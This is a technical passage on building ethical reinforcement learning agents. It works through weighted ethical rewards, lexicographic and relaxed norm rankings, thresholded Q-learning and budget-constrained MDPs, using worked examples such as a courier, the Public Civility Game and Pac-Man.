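In their 2021 reply on scalar rewards, Vamplew and colleagues made the related point that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has already learned what other trade-offs would require. An agent that has seen only the weighted sum must learn again under the new weight. Theorem 1 does not affect this argument, since the theorem concerns which policies are optimal at a given weight.

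The first of their two objections to the expressive power of weighted sums is that linear weights cannot favour policies in concave parts of the Pareto front. This does not apply to an ethical-optimal policy, which has the highest possible ethical total. Its values are therefore at the end of the front, where a large enough weight on the ethical reward always makes the policy optimal for the weighted sum.

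The second objection, that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, is partly right. A large enough weight ranks the finitely many deterministic policies exactly as the lexicographic order does, by ethical total first and task value second. Among randomised policies, it is guaranteed only to put the right ones at the top. Suppose one courier takes the shortcut on 0.5 per cent of rides and otherwise rides past the branch, for an ethical total of −0.01 and a task value of 9.005. Another takes the shortcut on about 31 per cent of rides and otherwise clears the branch, for an ethical total of exactly 0 and a task value of about 8.69. The lexicographic order ranks the second higher, but at a weight of 2 the first scores about 0.3 more. A weight above about 32 would correct this ranking, but other pairs with a smaller ethical difference would still be in the wrong order. This does not matter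 to an agent that finds an optimal policy. If training stops early and the agent has to use an imperfect policy, however, an ethically worse policy may have the higher weighted score.

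## Computing a sufficient weight

The *Ethical Embedding* algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues finds a sufficient weight without comparing every deterministic policy. It has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are optimal for some weights of the form $(1,w,w)$ with $w>0$, together with their values. This set is the *partial convex hull*.
2. Pick the policies in the set with the highest total ethical value $G$.
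3. Find a $w$ at which these policies score strictly higher than the rest of the set, from every state.

The output is the ordinary MDP with reward $R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$.

Ignoring policies outside the set is safe because, when $w^*$ is positive, the unethical policy that determines it ties for best at $w^*$ and so belongs to the set. The second step finds only ethical-optimal policies, because an ethical policy with a lower task value than another ethical policy is not optimal at any weight.

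However, the algorithm assumes that an ethical policy exists. For the passer-by at the locked gate whose rescue lowers his task reward by 20, the second step picks trespassing and the third returns a weight above 4, without any warning. A designer can detect this by first running the three-MDP test for an ethical policy.

### Value iteration on sets of vectors

For the first step, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt Convex Hull Value Iteration, which comes from Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*. Ordinary value iteration starts from a guess at the action-values and repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With several rewards, the best next action depends on the weights. Barrett and Narayanan therefore store a set of value vectors $\mathcal Q(s,a)$ for each state and action,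 with one vector for each way of continuing that is best at some weights. The update is

$$\mathcal Q(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\mathrm{hull}\bigcup_{a'}\mathcal Q(s',a').$$

The union covers every action the agent could take next, and "hull" removes the vectors that are not best at any weights. To add two sets, one adds each vector of the first to each vector of the second and prunes again.

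In their example, a guinea pig can reach one of four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). Pruning removes the last stash, even though no other stash is at least as good on both foods. If hay has weight $h$ and carrot $1-h$, the last stash scores $0.4+0.3h$ and the third always scores 0.6. The last stash outscores the third only when $h$ is above 2/3, and at those weights the pure hay stash outscores both.

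The courier's problem is small enough to do an update by hand. Both ethical rewards have the same weight, so pairs $(V_0,G)$ are sufficient. At the fallen branch, riding past is worth (10, 0) and clearing it is worth (9, 1). Each is best at some weight, so both stay. Now update the depot. The long road has no immediate reward, so its set is

$$(0,0)+0.9\times\{(10,0),(9,1)\}=\{(9,0),(8.1,0.9)\}.$$

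The shortcut contributes (10, −2). All three pairs survive pruning, and they are the values of her three policies.

Randomness increases the number of combinations to consider. Suppose a dispatcher sends her to the depot or straight to the branch with equal probability. She can combine any of three plans at the depot with either of two at the branch, which gives six averages. Taking the shortcut from the depot and clearing the branch when sent straight to it averages (9.5, −0.5). Pruning removes this combination because riding past the branch in both cases averages (9.5, 0).

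The proof of correctness considers one update under fixed weights. The highest weighted score in a sum of sets is the sum of the sets' highest weighted scores, and pruning never removes a highest-scoring vector. Each update therefore matches an update of ordinary value iteration at those weights. The same argument applies to any weights, so the method converges for all of them at once, as fast as ordinary value iteration does for one.

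However, each update takes more computation. With $d$ rewards and $n$ vectors per set, Barrett and Narayanan give an extra factor of $O(n^{2\lfloor d/2\rfloor})$, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give $O(n\log n)$. The first figure is for naive addition with any number of rewards, and Barrett and Narayanan note that faster methods exist for two or three. Weights of the form $(1,w,w)$ leave only two rewards. Each set is then a chain of edges in the plane, and one can add two chains by sorting their edges by slope.

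It is harder to say how large $n$ gets. In the worst case, all $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies are optimal for some weights, but $n$ can be far smaller. In Barrett and Narayanan's test grid world, where an agent fetches two resources past two enemies, only six policies were optimal for non-negative weights on the three rewards. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, handled generated environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of values.

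### The Public Civility Game

In this game, two agents cross a small grid to their own goals. The left agent, which is the one that learns, has the garbage in its way, and the right agent follows a fixed routine. Besides the ethical rewards of −10 for hitting the other agent and 10 for using the bin, the left agent gets a task reward of 20 at its goal and −1 at every other step. The partial convex hull has three policies:

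| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Optimal for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

These values fit a discount factor of 0.7. The unethical agent throws the garbage at once and receives a reward of −1 on each of three steps before it collects the 20, so its task value is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.7³ = 4.67. The regimented agent arrives one step later and the ethical agent two steps later. The ethical agent uses the bin on the step before it collects the 20, for a discounted reward of 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4.

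At weight $w$, the three policies score $4.67-10w$, $2.27$ and $0.59+2.4w$. The first two are equal at $w=2.40/10=0.24$ and the last two at the threshold of 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a margin of 0.01 and choose 0.71. The ethical policy then scores 2.294 against 2.27 for the regimented one, a lead of about one per cent, which is enough for optimality but leaves little room for error in learning. They report that an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did learn to take the garbage to the bin. (They solve the inequality only at the start state, although the third step asks for every state. An agent that always starts there needs no more.)

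The threshold of 0.7 depends on the discount factor. Using the bin takes one extra step, so when the regimented agent collects 20, the ethical agent gets −1 and collects its 20 one step later. This delay reduces the return by $20-(-1+20\gamma)=21-20\gamma$, and using the bin gives a reward of 10 at that same moment. The threshold is therefore $(21-20\gamma)/10$. It would be 0.3 with $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.1 with $\gamma=0.5$, and the chosen weight of 0.71 would be too low for $\gamma=0.5$.

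In 2022 the group extended the algorithm to start one stage earlier, from a list of norms and a score between −1 and 1 for how much each action promotes or demotes a moral value. Every violation then has a penalty of 1. Both ethical rewards in this game become a tenth as large, so the threshold is 7. The extension also simplifies the third step, which only has to compare the ethical-optimal values with those that have the next-highest ethical total, because the last edge of the hull sets the threshold.

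### Finding the threshold without the whole hull

If only the last edge matters, a designer with a model doesn't need the others. First find an ethical-optimal policy $\pi^*$ by deleting the actions that are not ethically greedy. Then solve the weighted MDP at any starting weight. If the solution $\rho$ scores higher than $\pi^*$, replace the weight with the ratio at which the two would tie,

$$w\leftarrow\frac{V_0^\rho-V_0^*}{G^*-G^\rho},$$

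and solve again. Below $w^*$ some policy always scores higher than $\pi^*$, so the weight rises in every round. It can take only finitely many values, one for each deterministic policy, and from a start at zero it stops exactly at $w^*$.

In the Public Civility Game, the unethical policy is optimal at $w=0$, and its ratio is 4.08/12.4, or about 0.33. At $w \approx 0.33$, the regimented policy is optimal, with a ratio of 0.7. At $w=0.7$, no policy scores higher than the ethical policy, so solving an ordinary MDP three times is enough. Any weight strictly above 0.7 is sufficient.

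### What each route needs to know

A designer can also use the bound from one-step ethical losses, or train agents at several weights and see which ones behave.

| Route | What the designer needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Transition probabilities and all rewards | The exact threshold, at a cost that grows with the number of policies on the hull |
| One-step bound | Transition probabilities, ethical rewards and the range of the task reward | A sufficient weight, often far too large |
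| Trial training | A simulator, a target for ethical performance and a weight large enough to start from | A weight that worked in trials, with no guarantee |

The one-step bound is far too large for the courier, and it is also loose in the Public Civility Game. Suppose the agent can waste its first step and still use the bin. The delay alone reduces ethical value by 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, so the smallest one-step loss $\Delta$ is at most 0.72. Task rewards span 21, so the bound is at least 21/(0.3 × 0.72) ≈ 97, while the true threshold is 0.7.

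The first two methods are both less reliable when an agent knows its environment only from experience. Barrett and Narayanan point out that learning algorithms can also use the hull update, but the sets are then estimates. The bound is more sensitive to estimation error because it depends on the smallest nonzero loss, and an estimated loss of 0.001 may really be zero.

### Searching by trial training

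Exact computation also becomes impractical in large environments. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, notes that earlier work had to shrink an apple-gathering game to a 3-by-4 grid with two agents to use the exact method. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, addressed a version with five agents and more than $10^{64}$ states.

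Each agent needs 40 apples to survive a season of 500 steps. Efficient agents succeed in 85 per cent of their attempts to pick up apples and inefficient ones in 15 per cent, so the inefficient agents depend on a shared donation box. An agent that has enough apples to survive receives an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and a penalty of 1 for taking one from the box.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first train a reference policy with a lexicographic algorithm that ranks ethics above the task. They then search for the weight by binary search, training agents on the weighted reward at each step and accepting the weight if the agents' total ethical return is within 4 of the reference. Starting from the interval between 0 and 10, six trials gave a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were. When new agents were trained at these weights, all five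 survived in 100 and 98 per cent of episodes respectively, compared with 10 and 66 per cent when the ethical weight was zero.

The tolerance of 4 is generous, given that the agents' reference returns add up to about 40 in the first setting and 29 in the second. A group that took three apples it didn't need could still pass. Adding up returns also hides which agents gain and which lose. In the second setting, the one inefficient agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 under the reference policy to 0 after the final training, and its task return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. The other four did slightly better, so the group's ethical total hardly changed.

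Binary search also assumes that every weight below some threshold fails and every weight above it passes. For one agent that learns optimally, this follows from the proof that a sufficient weight exists. With several agents, the outcome is at best an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, and one weight may allow several equilibria. Training is also noisy, so an adequate weight may fail its trial by chance, which makes the search discard all lower weights and end too high, or an inadequate weight may pass, which makes it end too low.

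Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more lowered task returns for little ethical gain. For a single agent, raising the weight further above the threshold would not change the optimal policies, so at least part of this loss probably comes from training. The loss is a practical reason to look for a small weight.

The search takes a lot of computation. The paper reports a total of 420 million steps for six trials averaging 70 million each, which excludes another 80 million for the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau proposes saving trials with Optimistic Linear Support, which uses the value vectors found so far to choose the next weight, whereas binary search uses only whether each trial passed or failed.

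Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) drop the search in *Safety embedding*, a report on work in progress. The lexicographic algorithm already adjusts internal weights as it trains, raising the weight on safety when the safety training loss is above its recent average and lowering it otherwise. They use the final internal weights as the reward weights, which removes six of the seven training runs. But the internal weights respond to recent changes in training loss, and nothing ensures that the final ones exceed the threshold. Their test environment is a driving simulator with continuous steering and throttle, where a finite sufficient weight may not exist.

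A trial that checks only average returns can also miss a small share of bad episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared four training methods in a survival game with a budget of one violation per episode. At the same mean return, agents from a sweep over linear weights had 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.04 for agents trained on a score for each whole episode. If violations are prohibited outright, an average of exactly zero would rule out bad episodes, but a search that tolerates a small average shortfall can accept a weight at which the agent behaves well in most episodes and badly in a few.

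## Norms ranked by importance

Adding all penalties into one ethical total fixes an exchange rate between violations of different norms. Designers often have only a ranking in mind: avoiding pedestrians matters more than stopping at red lights, and both matter more than a quick delivery. Number the norms 1 to $N$ from most to least important, let $R_i\le0$ be the penalty for violating norm $i$, and let $V_i$ be its value. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and narrow it one norm at a time:

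$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\ V_i^\pi=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}V_i^{\pi'}\Big\},\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

A policy is lexicographically optimal if it has the highest task value $V_0$ in $\Pi_N$. The value of a lower norm only has to be as high as the norms above it allow, whereas an ethical policy must maximise every norm's value at once.

### Why a best policy always exists

The earlier argument for ethical-optimal policies extends to ranked norms. In a finite discounted MDP, solving for $R_1$ alone and deleting every action that is not greedy leaves exactly the policies that maximise $V_1$ from every state. The second round repeats this for $R_2$ in the smaller MDP, comparing only the remaining actions. After $N$ rounds, solving the remaining MDP for the task reward gives a deterministic policy that is lexicographically optimal in the original problem.

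The procedure solves $N+1$ ordinary MDPs and needs no weights. It also works for praise. For example, the passer-by at the locked gate trespasses if praise ranks above duty.

### Weights that reproduce a ranking

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, restate a result that Sherali and Soyster published in 1983. It replaces the ranking with a weighted sum whose weights are powers of one number $b$:

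$$V_0+b\,V_N+b^2\,V_{N-1}+\dots+b^N\,V_1.$$

For every $b$ above some $b_0$, the lexicographically optimal solution maximises this sum.

The proof for a finite MDP compares a lexicographically optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a deterministic policy that is not. The score of $\pi^*$ minus the score of the other policy is a polynomial in $b$. Its leading term comes from the most important level on which the two policies differ, where $\pi^*$ scores higher, so the difference is positive once $b$ is large enough. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a single $b$ is large enough for all of them. Randomised optimal policies only mix optimal deterministic ones, as in the proof of the weight theorem, so they are lexicographically optimal too.

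Their restatement requires only that a solution respecting the order exists, which is not enough in general. The courier who chose her speed on a continuous scale had such a solution, not speeding at all, but no finite weight produced it.

The weights can grow quickly. Suppose the courier has three routes, and each violation has a penalty of 1:

| Route | Pedestrians ($V_1$) | Red lights ($V_2$) | Task ($V_0$) |
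|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Bridge | 0 | −1.01 | 10 |
| Market | −0.01 | 0 | 5 |

The canal is lexicographically optimal. It beats the bridge only if $0.01\,w_2>5$, so the weight on red lights must exceed 500. It beats the market only if $0.01\,w_1>w_2$, so the weight on pedestrians must be more than 100 times the weight on red lights, and therefore above 50,000. If a third norm is ranked above these two, on a map where a one per cent risk of breaking it avoids a full violation of the pedestrian norm, its weight must exceed five million. If the weights are powers of a single $b$, they grow even faster, because $b$ must exceed 500 and $b^2$ is then above 250,000.

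When norms conflict, a designer can no longer raise a weight just to be safe, as they could with a single ethical total. Weights of 60,000 and 550 select the canal. But if the designer raises only the weight on red lights, from 550 to 1,000, the market scores −595 and the canal −995, so the courier puts pedestrians at risk to avoid a red light.

### Computing the punishments

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) computes such weights for norms written as violation specifications. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning.) In an *Ordered Normative Restraining Bolt*, the designer supplies only the formulas and a total order over them, and no longer sets penalties by hand.

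Each norm becomes a separate objective. Its reward is −1 when its automaton detects a violation and 0 otherwise, so its value is minus the expected discounted number of violations. If every state has an action that is greedy for all the norms, a single policy minimises this number for each of them. This is the earlier test for an ethical policy, with one reward per norm. When norms conflict, the condition can fail, and the aim becomes a *prioritized compliance policy*, which is lexicographically optimal over the norms. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove by induction on the number of norms that such a policy always exists. Each induction step requires one of the remaining policies to be best for the next norm from every state, which the deletion procedure guarantees.

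To find the punishments, the method runs Convex Hull Value Iteration on the MDP combined with the automata, now with a separate weight for each norm, and selects the lexicographically best policy on the hull. A linear programme then finds the smallest punishments that make this policy score higher than every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin $\epsilon$. Finally, an ordinary Q-learning agent trains on the task reward minus the punishments.

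Their main theorem is that every optimal policy under these punishments is a prioritized compliance policy. Each also has the highest task value among such policies, because they all tie on the norms. The proof sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which is too weak because, with no margin, a worse policy can tie for best at the smallest punishments, as riding past the branch did for the courier at a weight of 1. The theorem holds when $\epsilon$ is positive. It concerns discounted counts and optimal policies, so it does not cover an agent whose policy is still suboptimal after training.

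Computing the punishments for two norms on a small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. It also requires the transition probabilities, and a designer who has those could find the policy directly by deleting actions, which for two norms means solving three ordinary MDPs. Computing the punishments is worthwhile mainly if another agent will train on them or if the norms will change.

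### Suspending a norm

Because the agent learns separate action-values for each norm, the designer can suspend one without starting again. Let $f_i(t)$ be 1 while norm $i$ is in force and 0 otherwise. The agent then picks the action with the highest

$$Q_0(s,a)+\sum_i r_i\,f_i(t)\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $r_i$ is the punishment for norm $i$. The designer may have to solve the linear programme again, but can reuse the convex hull.

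However, the stored action-values describe what happens if the agent returns to its old policy after the next step. The courier, for example, took the south road because a norm forbade the crowded lane at the north junction, leaving only a long detour. When the ban ends, the north road is faster, but her stored value for it still includes the detour. She therefore keeps going south and never reaches the junction where she would notice the difference. By the policy improvement theorem, her new policy does no worse under the new rules than her old one would, but finding the best policy requires more training.

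### What the merchant did

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the method on three maps of the merchant game. On one map, the merchant's highest norm was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. Given only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Given both, it went through the unavoidable dangerous area but stayed out of another, even though the route through the other area offered more resources. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains that breaking the lower norm once was the only way to fulfil the higher one.

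The computed punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller punishment. This is probably because the merchant already has an incentive to reach the market, where it earns its pay, while the extra resources give it an incentive to enter the second dangerous area. The punishments therefore depend on the task as well as the ranking, and 15.5 might be too small if the merchant earned less at the market.

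The other two maps used norms from the 2024 experiments, but the computed punishments were smaller than the hand-tuned ones. On one map, the punishment was 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload when attacked there, and the merchant behaved as before. On the last map, the punishment for extracting wood was 88.1, and a permission to extract wood when carrying none took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban.

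### Ranking actions without weights

*Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced in 1998, avoids weights altogether. The agent learns an action-value function for each objective and compares actions by the clipped values

$$CQ_i(s,a)=\min\big(Q_i(s,a),\,C_i\big),$$

where $C_i$ is a threshold above which the designer does not care about further improvement. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the highest $CQ_1$, narrows these to the ones with the highest $CQ_2$, and so on. From those left at the end, it takes the one with the highest task value.

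For a norm, full compliance corresponds to a threshold of 0. As Neufeld notes, penalties are never positive, so no $Q_i$ exceeds 0 and clipping changes nothing. The agent therefore keeps exactly the greedy actions. This is the same as the deletion procedure if $Q_i$ is the best value that the higher levels still allow, as *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it. In the small Pac-Man game, the method learned the same policy as a weighted sum did.

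A threshold below 0, meant to tolerate a few violations, can allow many. Suppose the courier has a threshold of −1 and passes ten junctions, each with a shortcut that breaks a norm at a penalty of 1. At the first junction, taking the shortcut and behaving perfectly afterwards has a value of −1, which meets the threshold, so she takes it because it is faster. The same calculation applies at every later junction, since $Q_1$ ignores penalties already incurred, and she commits ten violations. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) credits Vamplew and colleagues with finding this kind of failure in 2011, for objectives whose rewards arrive along the way and not only at the end.

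Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure, which occurs when rewards arrive only at the end. Their agent's higher objective is to reach a goal, which earns a single reward $R$ on arrival. Its lower objective is to avoid bad tiles. A detour of four moves achieves both. With discounting and a threshold of $R$, only the final move into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent maximises the higher objective alone, so it takes the shortest path and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold as long as the goal remains reachable, so the agent need never arrive, the same problem as with the courier who kept the wallet.

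Lowering the threshold to the discounted value of the detour does not help. The agent can then waste a step whenever the best remaining route still meets the threshold, and can do so again at the next step.

The original update rule also clips values too early. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the rule treats an inequality as an equality. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth 5 and meets the threshold. If the agent caps each next state's value at 5 first, it gets (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and rejects the action. This error doesn't occur with penalties and a threshold of 0, because there is nothing to clip.

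Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. Each update improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid worsening the objectives above it. They tested this on the two kinds of maze where the thresholded rule fails. When the higher objective had rewards along the way, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with 90 per cent success. When the higher objective had a reward only at the end, 4 of 10 did.

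### Convergence under a strict ranking

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning can work when the ranking is strict. Its *lexicographic Q-learning* updates each $Q_i$ as ordinary Q-learning does, except that the maximum over next actions is taken only over those within a tolerance $\tau>0$ of the best on every higher objective. The tolerance must be positive because estimates from experience almost never tie exactly. With $\tau=0$, which gives the 1998 algorithm, the agent would treat noise in the top objective as a real preference and ignore the lower ones.

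The method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually terminates. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. Finally, $\tau$ must be smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state.

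This last condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero gap. Read literally, it rules out ties, but if no two actions ever tied on the top objective, that objective would determine the whole policy and the lower ones would not matter. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong because the designer cannot know the gap in advance. They show that, for any tolerance $\tau$, the final policy loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the top two objectives. At $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 could allow the equivalent of one full violation.

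They also give a policy-gradient version, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It uses a Lagrange multiplier for each higher-priority objective, so each update follows a weighted sum whose weights change during training. It has the same guarantee as the underlying algorithm has for a single objective, which may be only that it finds a local optimum.

Experiments with neural networks gave mixed results. On a large grid with unsafe squares, where each step had a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction, the value-based method was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no task reward. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the three rival methods. In a simulated road junction, all the algorithms improved at reaching the destination but caused about as many collisions as random driving. Skalse and colleagues describe this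 as failing gracefully, but it means that the agent did not learn its most important norm, which was to avoid collisions.

### When the top norm always carries some risk

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler object to strict ranking itself. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying carries none.

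Taking away the garage does not solve the problem. Suppose the courier must choose between a route with a 0.0100 chance of hitting someone and one with a 0.0101 chance, and the riskier route earns 100 more on the task. A strict ranking selects the safer route. With a penalty of 1 per collision, a weighted sum agrees only if

$$w\,(0.0101-0.0100)>100,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>1{,}000{,}000.$$

Under the ranking, an agent would choose the same route even if the task difference were a million, or if the safer route broke every lower norm. Lower levels matter only when policies tie on all the levels above, and such ties hardly ever occur where every action slightly changes the risk of a collision. An agent that learns from experience also could not apply the ranking reliably, because it would need about two million rides on each route just to bring the standard error of the estimated difference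 down to the size of the difference itself.

As with a one-in-a-million risk of a minor offence, the designer could change the norm to permit some risk. A limit of 0.02 would make both routes acceptable, but the designer has to choose that limit. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead relax the ranking. They score a policy by

$$\zeta=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\text{task return}}{r_{\max}}\Big]+\sum_i b^{k_i}\,\mathbb E\Big[1-\frac{\text{violations of norm } i}{\text{maximum possible violations}}\Big],$$

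where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible task return and $k_i$ is the rank of norm $i$, counted from the bottom. Norms may share a rank. The formula resembles Sherali and Soyster's, but $b$ is deliberately too small to enforce the strict order.

If $r_{\max}$ is 100 and $b$ is 10, the courier's riskier route gains 1 on the task and loses 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 on the norm, so it scores much higher overall. The safer route, which a strict ranking would choose, scores higher only if $b$ is above 10,000. The drawback of this flexibility is that lower norms can now outweigh higher ones. At $b=10$, a policy may increase violations of one norm by one percentage point of the maximum if it reduces violations of the norm below by more than ten points. Choosing $b$ is therefore a moral judgement, although the designer makes it once for the whole ranking rather than for each pair of norms.

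### Searching for punishments in Pac-Man

They use $\zeta$ to choose punishments for agents that learn with neural networks, where Convex Hull Value Iteration is infeasible. A search program proposes a punishment for each norm, trains agents on the task reward minus the punishments, measures $\zeta$, and uses the results to choose the next proposal. For each set of norms, it made 100 proposals, with punishments between 50 and 5,000, and averaged the results of five trained policies per proposal. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy on one processor core, so a full search with runs that long takes about 2,500 core-hours.

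Since $\zeta$ is a weighted sum, one could also calculate the punishments directly from it. In the paper's Pac-Man maze, a perfect score is 1,795 and Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts. If the only norm forbids eating ghosts, $b=10$ gives a punishment of 10 × 1,795/4, or about 4,500 points, per ghost. The search produced a punishment of 1,637, in a range where raising it further changed little. A search can still help because training is imperfect, and because the learner discounts violations while $\zeta$ does not.

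The experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy's action probabilities in small steps. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and another required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. When both applied, the second ranked higher, so under the best policy Pac-Man would eat exactly one ghost. The table shows averages per game over 20 trained policies.

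| Norms | Algorithm | Deadlines missed | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| No ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Deadline | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Deadline | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
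| Both | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |

With both norms, PPO came close to the best policy, although it ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games. DQN, trained with the same punishments, missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and rarely won. Punishments that work for one learning algorithm can therefore fail for another, even with the same ranking and environment.

Another norm required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. When this norm was added to the conflict, PPO broke it only 0.003 times per game and won 90 per cent of games. Agents that learned from screen images also ate few ghosts under the ban, 0.0009 per game, but training failed when the ban and the deadline conflicted. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler attribute the failure to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the punishment.

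For the ban alone, the new method had a violation rate of 0.005, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two rival methods that plan with an abstract model of the game. The new method needs no such model, but it used more training.

The search does not always find the best punishments. When the norms required eating a ghost before reaching 100 points but permitted eating only the blue one, the selected punishments led DQN to miss 0.173 deadlines and eat 0.206 forbidden ghosts per game. Another set of punishments reduced these figures to 0.078 and 0.052 and lowered the score by only 41 points. That set is also better as measured by $\zeta$.

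For the same norms, they examined how $b$ affects the result. Larger values, which are closer to a strict ranking, reduced missed deadlines only slightly and led to many more forbidden ghosts. This supports the objection to strict ranking only indirectly, because they did not train an agent under one. They took the policies from the search at $b=10$ and checked which ones each other value of $b$ would have selected. A search under a strict ranking might have found better policies for it.

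## Norms that allow a limited amount of violation

A strict ranking fails when every action carries some risk, and a relaxed one leaves the acceptable risk implicit in the choice of $b$. With a *budget norm*, the designer explicitly sets how much violation the agent may commit above the unavoidable minimum, and the agent does its task as well as it can within that limit. If $c_i=-R_i$ is the penalty for a single step under norm $i$, and $C_i^\pi=-V_i^\pi$ is the expected discounted total, the problem is a constrained MDP with limits $C_i^\pi\le d_i$.

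### Solving for the best policy within a budget

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure $x$, and the problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,R_0(s,a)$$

over all $x\ge0$ that satisfy the flow equations for occupancy measures and the limits

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) note that this linear programming formulation is well known. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that the number of constraints makes such programmes hard to solve even for small state and action spaces.

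A single budget is feasible exactly when $d$ is at least the lowest expected penalty that any policy can reach, which the designer finds by solving one ordinary MDP. Several budgets can conflict even when each is feasible alone. Suppose the courier must either ride on the pavement or run a red light, each with a penalty of 1. She can bring either expected penalty down to 0, but they always add up to 1, so no policy keeps both within 0.4. In general, the budgets are jointly feasible exactly when

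$$\min_\pi\sum_i\lambda_i C_i^\pi\le\sum_i\lambda_i d_i\quad\text{for all weights }\lambda_i\ge0.$$

Here, equal weights of 1 show the conflict, since 1 is more than 0.8. If the budgets are feasible, an optimal policy exists, because the limits leave a closed and bounded part of the occupancy polytope.

With a separate limit on each norm, an agent cannot offset more violation of one norm with less violation of another. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style dilemmas with ranked norms, and its software can combine violations into a single cost for training. In one dilemma, an agent can flip a switch, which kills three people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills one. The paper's metric for judging policies gives a weight of 200 to the norm against personally harming someone and a weight of 1 to the fraction of five possible deaths that occur.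 If the training cost used these weights, flipping the switch would have a cost of 0.6 and pushing the bystander a cost of 200.2. A limit of 1 on the average combined cost would then permit about one push in 500 episodes, whereas a separate limit of 0 on personal harm would permit none.

### How much randomness a budget needs

The best policy within a budget may have to randomise, as when the courier had to split her rides between the shortcut and the long road. But with $k$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $k$ states, a result from Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

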